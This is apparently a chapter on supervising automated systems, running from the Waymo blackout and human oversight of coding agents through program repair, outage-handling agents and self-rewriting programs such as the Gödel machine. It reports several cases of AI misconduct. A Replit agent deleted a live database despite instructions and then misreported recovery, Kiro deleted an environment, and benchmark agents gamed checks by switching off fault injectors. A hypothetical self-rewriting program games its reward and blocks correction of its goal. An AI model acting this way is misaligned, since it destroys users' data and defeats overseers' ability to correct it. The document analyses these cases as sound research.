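3. The queue stops growing when the moving cars send only 12 requests a minute. At one request every ten minutes, that means 120 moving cars.
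4. Another 12 cars are talking to an assistant. The other 868 stand in the street and wait about 72 minutes for an answer.

The spare capacity that worked well for independent requests doesn't help here, because one cause affects every car. Doubling the staff, halving the time per answer, or making each car ask half as often would each raise the number of moving cars from 120 to 240. A company can't find 88 trained assistants in an evening, but it may be able to make one decision that covers every dark traffic light in the city.

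### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a similar problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and had the cars pull over, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

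This fits the calculation in outline, but Waymo's account doesn't include the number of assistants, the number of requests or the time each one took. If all 7,000 crossings had led to a one-minute request, the work would have taken about 117 hours, enough to occupy about 15 people for eight hours. A moderately sized team could have handled that average load, so the requests probably came in bursts, took longer than usual or went to a very small team.

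Lost connections may also have contributed, since the outage disrupted mobile networks too, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Some robotaxis also blocked others. A post from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that assistants might then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Each request would then take longer.

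Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. But the software contributed, because its requests for confirmation created the work that overwhelmed the staff. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its main remedy was to give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could proceed with fewer confirmations. This reduces the need for staff, but it also removes a human check in some of the situations for which Waymo had introduced it.

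Koopman also wants regulators to require proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could block roads as well as knock out traffic lights, so a rule that covers only traffic lights would not be enough.

### Supervising AI agents

AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, put ordinary office workers in the position of Bainbridge's operators. Anthropic published data in February 2026 on how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions behind them, this rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.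 (A turn is the work that the agent does between two messages from the user.)

These users seem to be moving from approving each step ("in the loop") to watching and stepping in if necessary ("on the loop"). That may be sensible, since constant approval can become a reflex. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone isn't proof of carelessness.

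The interruption rate is equally hard to interpret, because it shows that experienced users still pay some attention but not how many harmful actions they miss. Measuring that would require planting errors and counting how many the users catch, as Parasuraman did with the engine gauges. Anthropic also found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These questions help when the agent recognises its own uncertainty, but it will not ask when it is confidently wrong.

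The staffing formula applies to a single supervisor too. Suppose a programmer runs six agents, and each produces work every 12 minutes that takes three minutes to review. Reviewing all of it would take one and a half people. Either the agents wait for review, or the programmer cuts each review to two minutes and has no time for anything else.

Supervisors also need to understand the code they may have to repair. In a randomised trial published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete a task with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about debugging. Those with the assistant finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

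This was one short exercise with a chat assistant, so it provides little evidence about experts or long-term effects. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations also tended to score much better than those who just had it write the code. Still, debugging is the skill a programmer needs most when an agent fails, and a refresher course can't restore it in someone who never learned it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

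Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

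These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 14 requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not limit how many cases one person may supervise or set a deadline by which that person must be able to respond.

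## Software that diagnoses and repairs other software

People are slow to take over and expensive to keep on call, so companies have long wanted software to do the repairs. In October 2001 IBM published an anonymous manifesto for "autonomic computing", named after the autonomic nervous system, which controls heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. IBM argued that administrators could no longer keep up with the growing complexity of computer systems.

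The costs supported this argument. Scientific American's *Autonomic Computing* cites a 2002 Berkeley study, which found that labour for large networked systems cost three to 18 times as much as equipment. Between a third and half of the total budget went on preventing crashes or recovering from them.

### What IBM's cycle needs in advance

The manifesto listed eight characteristics of an autonomic system. Among other things, the system would keep track of its own parts, adapt to changes, repair itself after damage and anticipate what its users would do. In 2003 IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess described the cycle it would follow: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The four stages share a store of knowledge about the system and correspond closely to the four steps of a recovery.

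| Stage | In the invoicing program | What somebody must supply first |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Count the failed attempts on each invoice | A choice of what to measure |
| Analyse | Treat five failures as a stuck invoice | A description of what is normal |
| Plan | Choose the dead-letter queue | A list of responses and a rule for choosing |
| Execute | Move the invoice | Permission and a working connection |

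The cycle works well when the right-hand column is complete. Much of it is now routine, since Kubernetes and similar systems constantly compare what is running with what should be running and correct the difference. But the cycle can only set aside the invoice with quantity 0, because nobody put "charge for 0.4 hours" on the list of responses.

David Patterson at Berkeley objected instead to systems that hid their workings from the people who ran them. He preferred systems like the computer of the starship Enterprise, which engineers can still open and understand. His group built an email server with an "undo" function that left a person to decide what had been a mistake. According to Scientific American, if an administrator deleted a mailbox by mistake, the operator could rewind the server to an earlier point, correct the mistake and have the software replay everything that had happened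 since.

### How automatic program repair works

Automatic program repair tries to remove one item from the list of things people must supply, the response itself. The usual method has four steps:

1. **Locate the suspect code.** The tool runs the program's tests and records which lines each test executes. Lines that run mostly in failing tests are the most suspicious.
2. **Generate candidate patches.** The tool changes the suspicious lines by deleting them, copying code from elsewhere in the program, filling in a template or asking a language model.
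3. **Run the tests on each candidate.**
4. **Keep a candidate that passes them all.**

One common formula for the first step, called Ochiai, gives each line the score f / √(F × (f + p)), where F is the number of failing tests, f is the number of failing tests that execute the line, and p is the number of passing tests that execute it. For example, the original seven-line invoicing program could have nine passing tests on ordinary invoices and one failing test with quantity 0. All ten tests execute line 4, the division, so it scores 1/√10, or about 0.32. Only the failing test executes line 7, which returns the invoice to the queue, so line 7 scores 1.

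The tool will therefore start with line 7. That makes some sense, because a retry limit belongs there, but no change to that line can produce the right price.

### A repair that passes every test

GenProg, the best-known early tool, appeared in 2009. It makes random edits, keeps the variants that pass the most tests, and combines and edits those again, much as a breeder selects plants. Its developers demonstrated it on the Zune's date routine with seven tests, two of which the original code failed. GenProg took 42 seconds on average and produced a repair equivalent to this:

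```
1  year = 1980
2  while days > 365:
3      if year is a leap year:
4          if days > 366:
5              year = year + 1
6          days = days - 366
7      else:
8          days = days - 365
9          year = year + 1
```

The repair moves the subtraction out of the inner test, so `days` now falls on every pass and the loop must end. On 31 December 2008 the routine reaches 2008 with `days` at 366. The condition on line 4 is false, so the year stays the same, and line 6 reduces `days` to 0, which ends the loop with the correct year.

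The demonstration program only had to print the year, so by that standard the repair was correct. A music player also needs the day, and day 0 of 2008 doesn't exist. The patch would have failed an eighth test that checked for day 366, but someone would have had to foresee the need for that test.

Researchers call this overfitting. The tests specify the program's behaviour on only a few inputs, and many wrong programs behave correctly on those inputs. Even a program containing only a list of the seven expected answers would pass. This is the test-oracle problem again, made worse because the tool tries thousands of candidates and stops at the first one that passes.

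In 2012 GenProg's developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs, for about $8 each in computing costs. Three years later a group that included Fan Long and Martin Rinard, two of RCV's developers, examined the patches and judged only two of the 55 bugs correctly repaired. Many patches had passed because the test scripts never checked the program's output. Most of the patches amounted to deleting a feature, which stops it from crashing but does not repair it.

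### Ares: reusing handlers that already exist

GenProg changes the source code, which helps the next run. A tool for runtime repair has to save the present one. RCV does this by supplying a zero, without checking beforehand whether that will work. Gu, Sun and colleagues, in *Automatic Runtime Recovery via Error Handler Synthesis*, presented a more careful tool for Java programs in 2016. Their tool, Ares, steps in when an exception has no handler, or only a catch-all one like line 6 of the invoicing program. It then tries two strategies:

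- **Error transformation** turns the exception into a type for which the programmers did write a handler.
- **Early return** abandons the current function and gives its caller an empty value.

Ares often has several candidates, because many functions may be waiting for one another at the moment of the error. It copies the program's state into a sandbox, a closed environment that cannot affect the real system, and continues the program there with each candidate in turn. It then applies the most promising one to the real program.

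In one test, a function in the Tomcat web server looked up a user's password record, got nothing because the username didn't exist, and crashed when it tried to use the result. The programmers had written a check for an empty result, but put it one line too late. Ares returned an empty value to the caller, as the developers' patch does.

Ares recovered from 39 of 52 real bugs (31 of 43 in large Java programs and 8 of 9 in Android apps). Gu and colleagues attribute the 13 failures to a lack of error handling in the programs. Ares depends on the error handling that programmers wrote for other errors, so it helps least in programs that have little of it.

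### Error handlers written by language models

*LLM as Runtime Error Handler*, since renamed *Towards Agentic Runtime Healing* (2024), introduced Healer, a system that uses a language model to write handlers for errors nobody anticipated. When a Python program hits such an error, Healer sends the model the error message and the program's state, then runs the code the model returns. With GPT-4, Healer got programs past about 73% of the errors, but these were small programs from programming competitions.

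Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the test to real software in *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories*, using 265 errors collected from 18 projects. Most of the errors came from the data libraries pandas and NumPy. The program pauses at each error, and an agent can read the project's source code, inspect the values in memory and submit code to run inside the paused program. The program then continues after the failed statement. The agent can also decline and let the program crash.

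These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, which did best with most of the methods:

| Method | Program continued to completion | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Healer | 29.4% | 17.0% |
| OpenHands | 29.8% | 21.5% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 36.6% | 24.5% |
| Codex | 38.1% | 28.7% |

The last three are general coding agents. Unlike Healer, they can explore the project before they act, which probably explains part of their lead. Of the programs that continued running with Healer, over 40% gave a wrong result.

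The rates apply only to errors that an agent could in principle repair on the spot, because the researchers had removed cases such as exhausted memory. They also ran each method only once per error. However, these agents are general tools that nobody had trained for this job.

A repair that passes the test can still do harm. Pillow, an image library, raises an error when an image file is incomplete. One agent turned on a global option that makes Pillow accept such files. The program continued, but the option also made Pillow skip some later checks on other images. Other repairs deleted a cache file or started another program.

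Tan and colleagues built HealGuard, which marks every value a repair has changed, much as RCV does, and follows it through the rest of the run. If a marked value might reach an operation the developers have declared protected, such as deleting a file, HealGuard blocks it. It flagged 95 (17.4%) of 545 repairs that had passed their tests.

In a separate trial on 342 unsafe and 342 safe cases, HealGuard blocked all the unsafe ones but also 234 of the safe ones, so some of the 95 flagged repairs were probably harmless. The researchers accept these false alarms because a wrongly blocked repair only leads to the crash that would have happened anyway. That is reasonable, but it makes the guard less useful where the crash itself does the most damage. The researchers advise against using such repairs in production without declared protections and stronger isolation.

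### Agents that handle outages

Repairing a large service requires different skills, because the code may not be at fault. The cause may be a setting, a disk or the interaction of two programs that each work correctly. Several benchmarks now test AI agents on this work, which engineers call site reliability engineering. IBM's ITBench and Microsoft's AIOpsLab were among the first. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a harder benchmark with 90 problems.

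Each problem in the SREGym benchmark runs a live application, such as a hotel-booking site, on Kubernetes and injects a fault. The agent can read logs and measurements and run commands. The agent must submit a diagnosis and then end the failure. A language model grades the diagnosis with a checklist, and its grades agreed with a human expert's in 95 of 100 cases. A program checks whether the application has recovered. Some runs add noise, meaning small, unrelated disturbances that clear up by themselves.

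| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Failure ended | Both | Both, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Stratus, an agent built to handle outages, can undo a failed repair and try another. When noise was present, all the agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly. Some found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit the disturbance they were investigating.

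Thirteen of the problems involve kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lack, and the agents did much worse on these. Without noise, Claude Code got both parts right 60.8% of the time on problems from the older benchmarks and 28.2% of the time on the new ones. When a disk returned intermittent read errors, Claude Code and Stratus attributed the fault to the application in every run and never examined the disk. In the metastable failures, agents usually found the setting that caused too many retries, but none identified both components sustaining the failure.

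Many successful repairs came without a correct diagnosis. Claude Code ended the failure 54% of the time when its diagnosis was wrong, compared with 84% when it was right. Sometimes the agent noticed that the failure persisted and kept trying other things. In other cases it matched a symptom to a standard remedy, which is often enough to restore service, as with AWS's empty DNS record, but leaves the underlying fault for someone else to find.

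Benchmarks can give agents too much credit for repairs. Clark and colleagues point out that a script that just keeps restarting programs could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems in ITBench, because the restarts clear the alert. In ITBench and AIOpsLab, an agent can also find the program that injects the fault and switch it off.

Newer models have been tested mainly on diagnosis. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested models on 59 ITBench outages in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. Under the strict scoring, a model that names only one of an outage's two causes gets no points, and a model that names both causes plus two healthy components gets half. The companies behind these three models have since released stronger ones, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

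Choosing the repair may be harder than finding the cause. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) gave models written incident reports and compared their answers with what engineers had recorded. It found that choosing the right action requires knowledge of the particular system that the symptoms don't provide. The study used older models and scored answers largely by their similarity to the reference text, so it is better evidence for this explanation than for how much harder choosing the repair is.

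### Agents in production

Companies publish little about how often such agents succeed on real outages. In 2024, Meta reported results for a system that searches recent code changes for the cause of an incident. Meta tested it on past incidents in its web code, using only what engineers knew when each investigation began. The right change was among the system's top five suggestions 42% of the time. The system only made suggestions, so a wrong one gave an engineer some unnecessary reading.

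An agent with permission to act can do more damage. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit and had told it to make no further changes. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then reported that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced a stricter separation between test and live databases.

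In December 2025, AWS engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro resolve a problem in a live system. According to the Financial Times, the agent deleted and recreated the whole environment, and a service that shows customers their costs was down for 13 hours in part of China. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer's account had wider permissions than intended. Both descriptions can be true, since the agent chose the action and its permissions allowed it. Clark and colleagues also cite a March 2026 news report that Amazon had tightened its controls on code after several outages, including one that AI had caused.

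Companies therefore tend to decide which repairs need human approval by how easily someone can undo them. Software restarts programs, replaces failed machines and reverses recent configuration changes without human approval. Changes to source code usually wait for a reviewer. Microsoft's agent for outages, introduced in 2025, can ask for approval before it changes a live system, or act alone if the customer allows it. AWS launched an agent the same year that investigates outages and proposes a plan for staff to carry out.

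An approval step is also software, and practitioners surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) report that it can fail if developers build the logic around it incorrectly. Its reliability also depends on the habits of the person who clicks "approve".

### How agents get stuck

An agent that repairs other software can itself get stuck in a loop. At each step, a language model reads a record of the task so far and chooses an action, and the agent adds the action and its result to the record. If the agent searches the log for "quantity 0", finds nothing and keeps repeating the search, each repeat makes the record longer, so the complete state is always new even though nothing useful has changed. Jolt missed the same kind of loop in indent, where each pass added a character to the output.

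A useful check for loops has to ignore the part of an agent's state that grows. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) count a loop when an agent repeats a tool call with the same inputs and gets the same result. By this definition, an agent that checks every minute whether a server has restarted isn't looping as long as the answer changes.

By this definition, loops are common, at least in small models. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of its runs on a set of programming tasks. Agents often replace the older entries in a long record with a summary so that the record fits into the model's input. With summaries, Qwen3-8B looped in 57.3% of its runs.

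The researchers also tested the effect of the record directly, by comparing what the agent did at 300 points with and without its latest action in the record. It repeated that action in 48.8% of samples when the entry was deleted and 3.3% when it was kept. However, about a quarter of all runs with summaries repeated a call that was still in the record word for word, so missing entries are only part of the cause.

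Other studies count differently:

- MAST, a list of failure types that researchers at UC Berkeley compiled in 2025, attributes 15.7% of failures in systems of several agents to repeated steps and 12.4% to agents that don't recognise when to stop. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that investigate outages, prints the same two percentages, which probably come from the original study and so don't confirm it.
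- *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model made an identical tool call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its samples. Another model got stuck announcing that it was giving up, without stopping.
- Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the total. This is a minimum, because their tool can't see loops that arise only from the model's behaviour.

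It is less clear how much damage the repetition does. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others, according to Chen and colleagues, but hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures. Checking something twice can also be sensible during an outage. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful investigations and 59% of its failed ones.

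A training experiment by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained Qwen3-8B to choose the action that had eventually got it out of a loop over the one it had repeated. Its loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1% and it needed a third as many steps, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The success rate of the larger Qwen3-32B rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The small model apparently looped mostly when it could not find a better action, so without the loop it failed in fewer steps.

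### Step budgets, repetition checks and asking for help

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 25 as an example and warns that a limit also cuts off long tasks that were going well. Most agent frameworks offer a step limit, but Hou and colleagues found that developers leave it out, set it badly or put it where it doesn't cover the loop. In one project, the program called the model again whenever the model's output included another web search request, so the loop could end only when an output didn't include one.

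Step limits also multiply when agents call other agents. If an agent with 25 steps can call a helper at each step, and each helper can call a third agent in the same way, the third level can take 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 steps without any agent exceeding its limit. A single limit for the whole task avoids this.

A repetition check can intervene sooner by blocking the repeated action, adding a hint to try something else, or returning the program to an earlier checkpoint. Blocking alone doesn't stop the model from trying to repeat the action. When Chen and colleagues blocked repeated calls, Qwen3-8B still attempted one in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as before.

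An agent can also get help from a more capable model. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, tested this with Jev, a fast, cheap model that picks actions from a list without writing out any reasoning. Their program treats two situations as the same if selected facts match, such as the agent's location and what it is carrying, ignoring the history and the step count. When Jev is about to take the same action in the same situation for the third time, a large language model takes over for at most two actions and then returns control to Jev.

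In one household task, Jev had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave. It put an uncooled one in, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. The larger model took the tomato out, and Jev finished the task six steps later. Without the larger model's help, Jev had still not finished when it reached the limit of 100 steps.

| Tasks completed | Household | Map reading | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
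| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev, repeated actions replaced by its next choice | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev with brief help (average of seven larger models) | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| Larger models throughout (average of seven) | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

On the household tasks, brief help cost 71% less on average than using the larger model throughout. It fell short in the cooking games, probably because some actions there are irreversible. The check reacts only once the agent has begun to repeat itself, and the agent may already have ruined an ingredient by then.

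The larger model can also get stuck, and then the only option left is to ask a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that a stuck agent return its partial results and ask the user for guidance. For an agent handling an outage, this means stopping while it can still leave the system in a safe state and giving the person a list of what it has changed.

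## Programs that rewrite themselves

A repair agent that gets stuck on an outage today will probably get stuck on a similar one next month, because its code doesn't change as it works. Somebody has to study the failure and improve the agent. A self-rewriting system does part of that job by changing its own code and then running the new version.

### What a program can change about itself

Systems that improve themselves differ in how much of themselves they can alter:

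| What changes | In the invoicing program | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The retry limit rises from five to seven | Training adjusts the network's weights |
| Code around a fixed model | A new line handles flat charges | An agent writes itself a better editing tool |
| The mechanism that makes the changes | The program rewrites its rule for accepting new lines | An agent rewrites the procedure by which it improves itself |

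Programs routinely change their own parameters. PyTorch, for example, halves its scaling factor after an overflow. Such changes only select among behaviours the programmers provided, but new code can add others. If the program can also change the mechanism that makes these changes, it may get better at improving itself, but it may also remove the test that would have caught a bad change.

### The Gödel machine

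*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the most ambitious design. The program can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, as soon as it finds a mathematical proof that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel because, like Gödel's formula, it refers to itself.

The machine runs for a limited number of steps and can receive a reward at each one. Its utility at any moment is the expected total of the rewards still to come. It begins with an ordinary program for its task, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms, statements that it accepts without proof. They describe:

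- how each instruction changes the contents of the machine's memory
- which events count as rewards, what actions cost, and how these add up to the utility
- what the designer knows about how the outside world reacts
- the machine's starting state, including the code of the proof searcher
- the usual rules of arithmetic, probability and text handling

It isn't circular for a program to contain a description of itself, since a program can include a routine that prints its own text. The machine then works as follows:

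1. The searcher runs a short program called a proof technique, which builds a proof line by line. It can add a line only by quoting an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording something it has observed in the machine's memory, so no invalid step can get in.
2. The proof technique also writes a candidate for the new code.
3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof has this form, where t is a moment in the near future:

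```
utility if the machine switches to the new code at time t
    > utility if it keeps the present code at time t
```

4. If so, and if there is still time before t, the machine hands control to the new code. The new code may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

A proof technique can run forever, and no general test can identify all the ones that will, so Schmidhuber uses a timeout. The designer gives each technique a probability, and the searcher works in rounds, each about twice as long as the one before. In each round, a technique gets a share of the steps proportional to its probability. The searcher stops any technique that uses up its share or makes an error such as dividing by zero, and undoes its effects.

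This search takes at most a constant multiple of the steps that the fastest technique needs, but the constant can be enormous. Suppose a technique consists of ten instructions, each chosen from 64 equally likely ones, so that its probability is 1 in 2^60. If it needs 1,000 steps, it gets enough time only in round 70, and the searcher may have used 2^71 steps by the end of that round. At a billion steps a second, that takes about 75,000 years. Schmidhuber hopes that the machine would first find a proof that speeds up the searcher itself.

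### What the proof covers

In step 3, keeping the present code includes continuing to search, so the proof also accounts for every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. If a much better one were likely to turn up soon, waiting would have the higher utility and the proof would fail. Schmidhuber calls rewrites that pass this test globally optimal.

The guarantee that a rewrite is useful depends on the axioms used to prove it. They have to be consistent, because from a contradiction the program could prove anything, including that a ruinous rewrite is useful. They also have to be true. If they assume that memory never loses a bit, the proof may not hold for a machine whose memory sometimes does. The engineers of Ariane 5 made this kind of mistake when they relied on a safety margin that existed only for Ariane 4. The utility function also has to express what the machine's owner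 wants, and no proof can check that it does.

Even with perfect axioms, the machine will miss some good changes. Gödel's theorem implies that some true statements can't be proved from its axioms, and "this rewrite is useful" can be one of them. Rice's theorem suggests a similar limit. Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. He adds that it may be simple to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the brief time the change takes. This is a fair reply to the objection from Rice's theorem, but the machine must also find its proof within the time and memory it has, which is probably the tighter limit.

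He adds that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans can't do much either. That seems wrong, since engineers routinely adopt changes based on tests, without proof, and can withdraw a change that turns out badly.

### Trusting a successor

A program that rewrites itself may produce a version that makes further rewrites. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this situation in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors that are like itself and have similar goals, much as one floor tile continues the pattern of the last.

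An agent might act only when it has proved, in some proof system T, that the action is safe. Before building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T, it must prove that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe, because it can't list everything the successor will do. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, this is what trust means between agents that reason by strict logic from the same axioms.

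A theorem by the logician Martin Löb stands in the way. It states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. The proof uses a self-referring sentence, as Turing's argument did:

1. Construct a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then P is true".
2. Suppose T proves L. T can check that proof, so it also proves "T proves L". Together these give P, so T proves P.
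3. T can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
4. By assumption T also proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Combined with step 3, this gives "if T proves L, then P is true", which is L.
5. So T proves L, and by step 2 it proves P.

Now let P be "it is safe to double every invoice". If the agent could prove in general that an equally strong successor's proofs are reliable, it could prove the assumption in step 4 for this P, and therefore prove that doubling every invoice is safe. It could prove the same of every other action, so its own proofs would be worthless.

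A self-rewriting program can prove that a successor is reliable if the successor uses a weaker proof system. But that successor can in turn do this only for a still weaker one, so each generation can prove less than the last. This limit is consistent with Schmidhuber's theorem, which describes what follows once the program has a proof. It suggests, however, that such proofs will be hard to find for rewrites that let the new code rewrite itself again.

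Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed technical ways around the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem but regarded them as partial. They left open what rule a self-modifying agent should use if it reasons with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong noted in the same year that the theorem doesn't block such agents. An agent that is 99% sure of its successor doesn't need to prove that the successor is always right.

Armstrong did not show that probabilistic agents preserve their goals, but *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. It uses versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best in advance instead of making a new choice at each moment.

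If a program relies on probabilities instead of proofs, small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving the system's goals, independently of the others, the chance that 100 rewrites in a row all do so is only 37%. With an error rate of one in a million per rewrite, it is 99.99%. People who favour proofs argue that only proofs could justify so much confidence over a long series of rewrites.

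One can also keep part of the system fixed. If every version is evaluated with the same outside tests, no version has to verify the next.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They replaced the proof with a benchmark because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help. For example, a new testing tool might seem obviously useful to a coding agent, but it could confuse the language model that has to use it.

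The system starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats these steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system keeps an archive of agents and picks one of them. High scorers are more likely to be picked, and so are agents with few offspring.
2. **Edit.** The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature and adds it to a copy of its own code.
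3. **Test.** The new agent works on benchmark tasks.
4. **Keep or discard.** The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A new agent doesn't have to beat its parent to stay in the archive, and a mediocre agent can lead to a good one many rounds later. A Gödel machine, by contrast, would never switch to code that looked worse. The archive also protects against bad luck in testing. Each new agent first gets only ten tasks, because full tests are expensive. An agent that can solve half of all such tasks will solve three or fewer out of ten about one time in six, but it would still have some chance of becoming a parent.

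After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to manage long inputs, and a form of peer review.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so the system did not get better at modifying agents as the agents improved. The other kept no archive and always modified the latest agent. Both did worse than the full system, so the gains did not come simply from making many attempts.

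The starting agent was deliberately simple, so part of the gain came from adding tools that human designers would have included from the start. The language model, the archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed throughout, and people had chosen the benchmarks. The system therefore belongs mostly in the second row of the table above, although an agent that improves its editing tools gets better at editing itself.

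The method relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving its own code. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which a score rose but what it was meant to measure did not improve.

### Later systems

Several systems have since relaxed one of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which addresses the link between coding and self-improvement. Its name refers to Julian Huxley, whose term "clade" means an ancestor together with all its descendants, and it guides its search by a measure of the whole clade. Suppose agent A scores 45% and its descendants never exceed 46%, while agent B scores 38% but has a descendant at 55%. A search by clade would favour B as a parent, despite its lower individual score. The drawback is that an agent needs some descendants before the system can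 measure its clade.

Live-SWE-agent writes and changes its own tools while it works on a task, rather than evolving over many generations, so it is close to runtime repair. The survey reports that it repairs software faults well, but doesn't suggest that this removes the need to test whether the fault is gone.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, let the agent change the procedure it uses to modify itself. Gödel Agent replaces parts of its own program while running. The paper reports gains in more than one field. The two systems come closest to Schmidhuber's idea of a system with no fixed part, but they lack his proofs. Somebody still has to choose a measure of success, and the more of itself a system can change, the more ways it has to raise its score without doing the job.

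### A program rewarded for not crashing

Suppose the invoicing firm replaces its seven-line program with a self-rewriting one, and rewards it for sending invoices without raising exceptions.

With the empirical method, the firm might run ten tests, nine with ordinary invoices and one with a quantity of 0. The program passes the last test if it doesn't crash. A version that sets the unit price to 0 whenever the quantity is 0 passes all ten. This is ordinary overfitting, but a self-rewriting system can make it worse, because later versions keep the rule and may add code that depends on it.

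With the Gödel machine, the firm writes its goal as a utility function. Each invoice sent earns one point, each exception costs one, and each step of calculation costs a tiny fraction of a point. The machine could then find a short proof in favour of this new line:

```
unit price = 0
```

The line applies to every invoice, including the one for 4 units at 50. It never raises an exception, every invoice goes out, and the machine avoids the work of dividing. Hardly any later rewrite could do better, so waiting would only lose points. The proof is correct, and the machine installs the line.

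Although the tests cover only ten invoices and the proof covers every invoice the firm will ever send, the tests do less damage here. They happen to include nine correct prices, and the firm can add an eleventh test when a customer complains. The Gödel machine evaluates each rewrite with its present utility function, which prevents careless changes to its goal but also prevents the correction of a mistaken one. Restoring the division would lower the utility as the firm defined it, so the machine will never find a proof in favour of the correction, and somebody has to change the function from outside.

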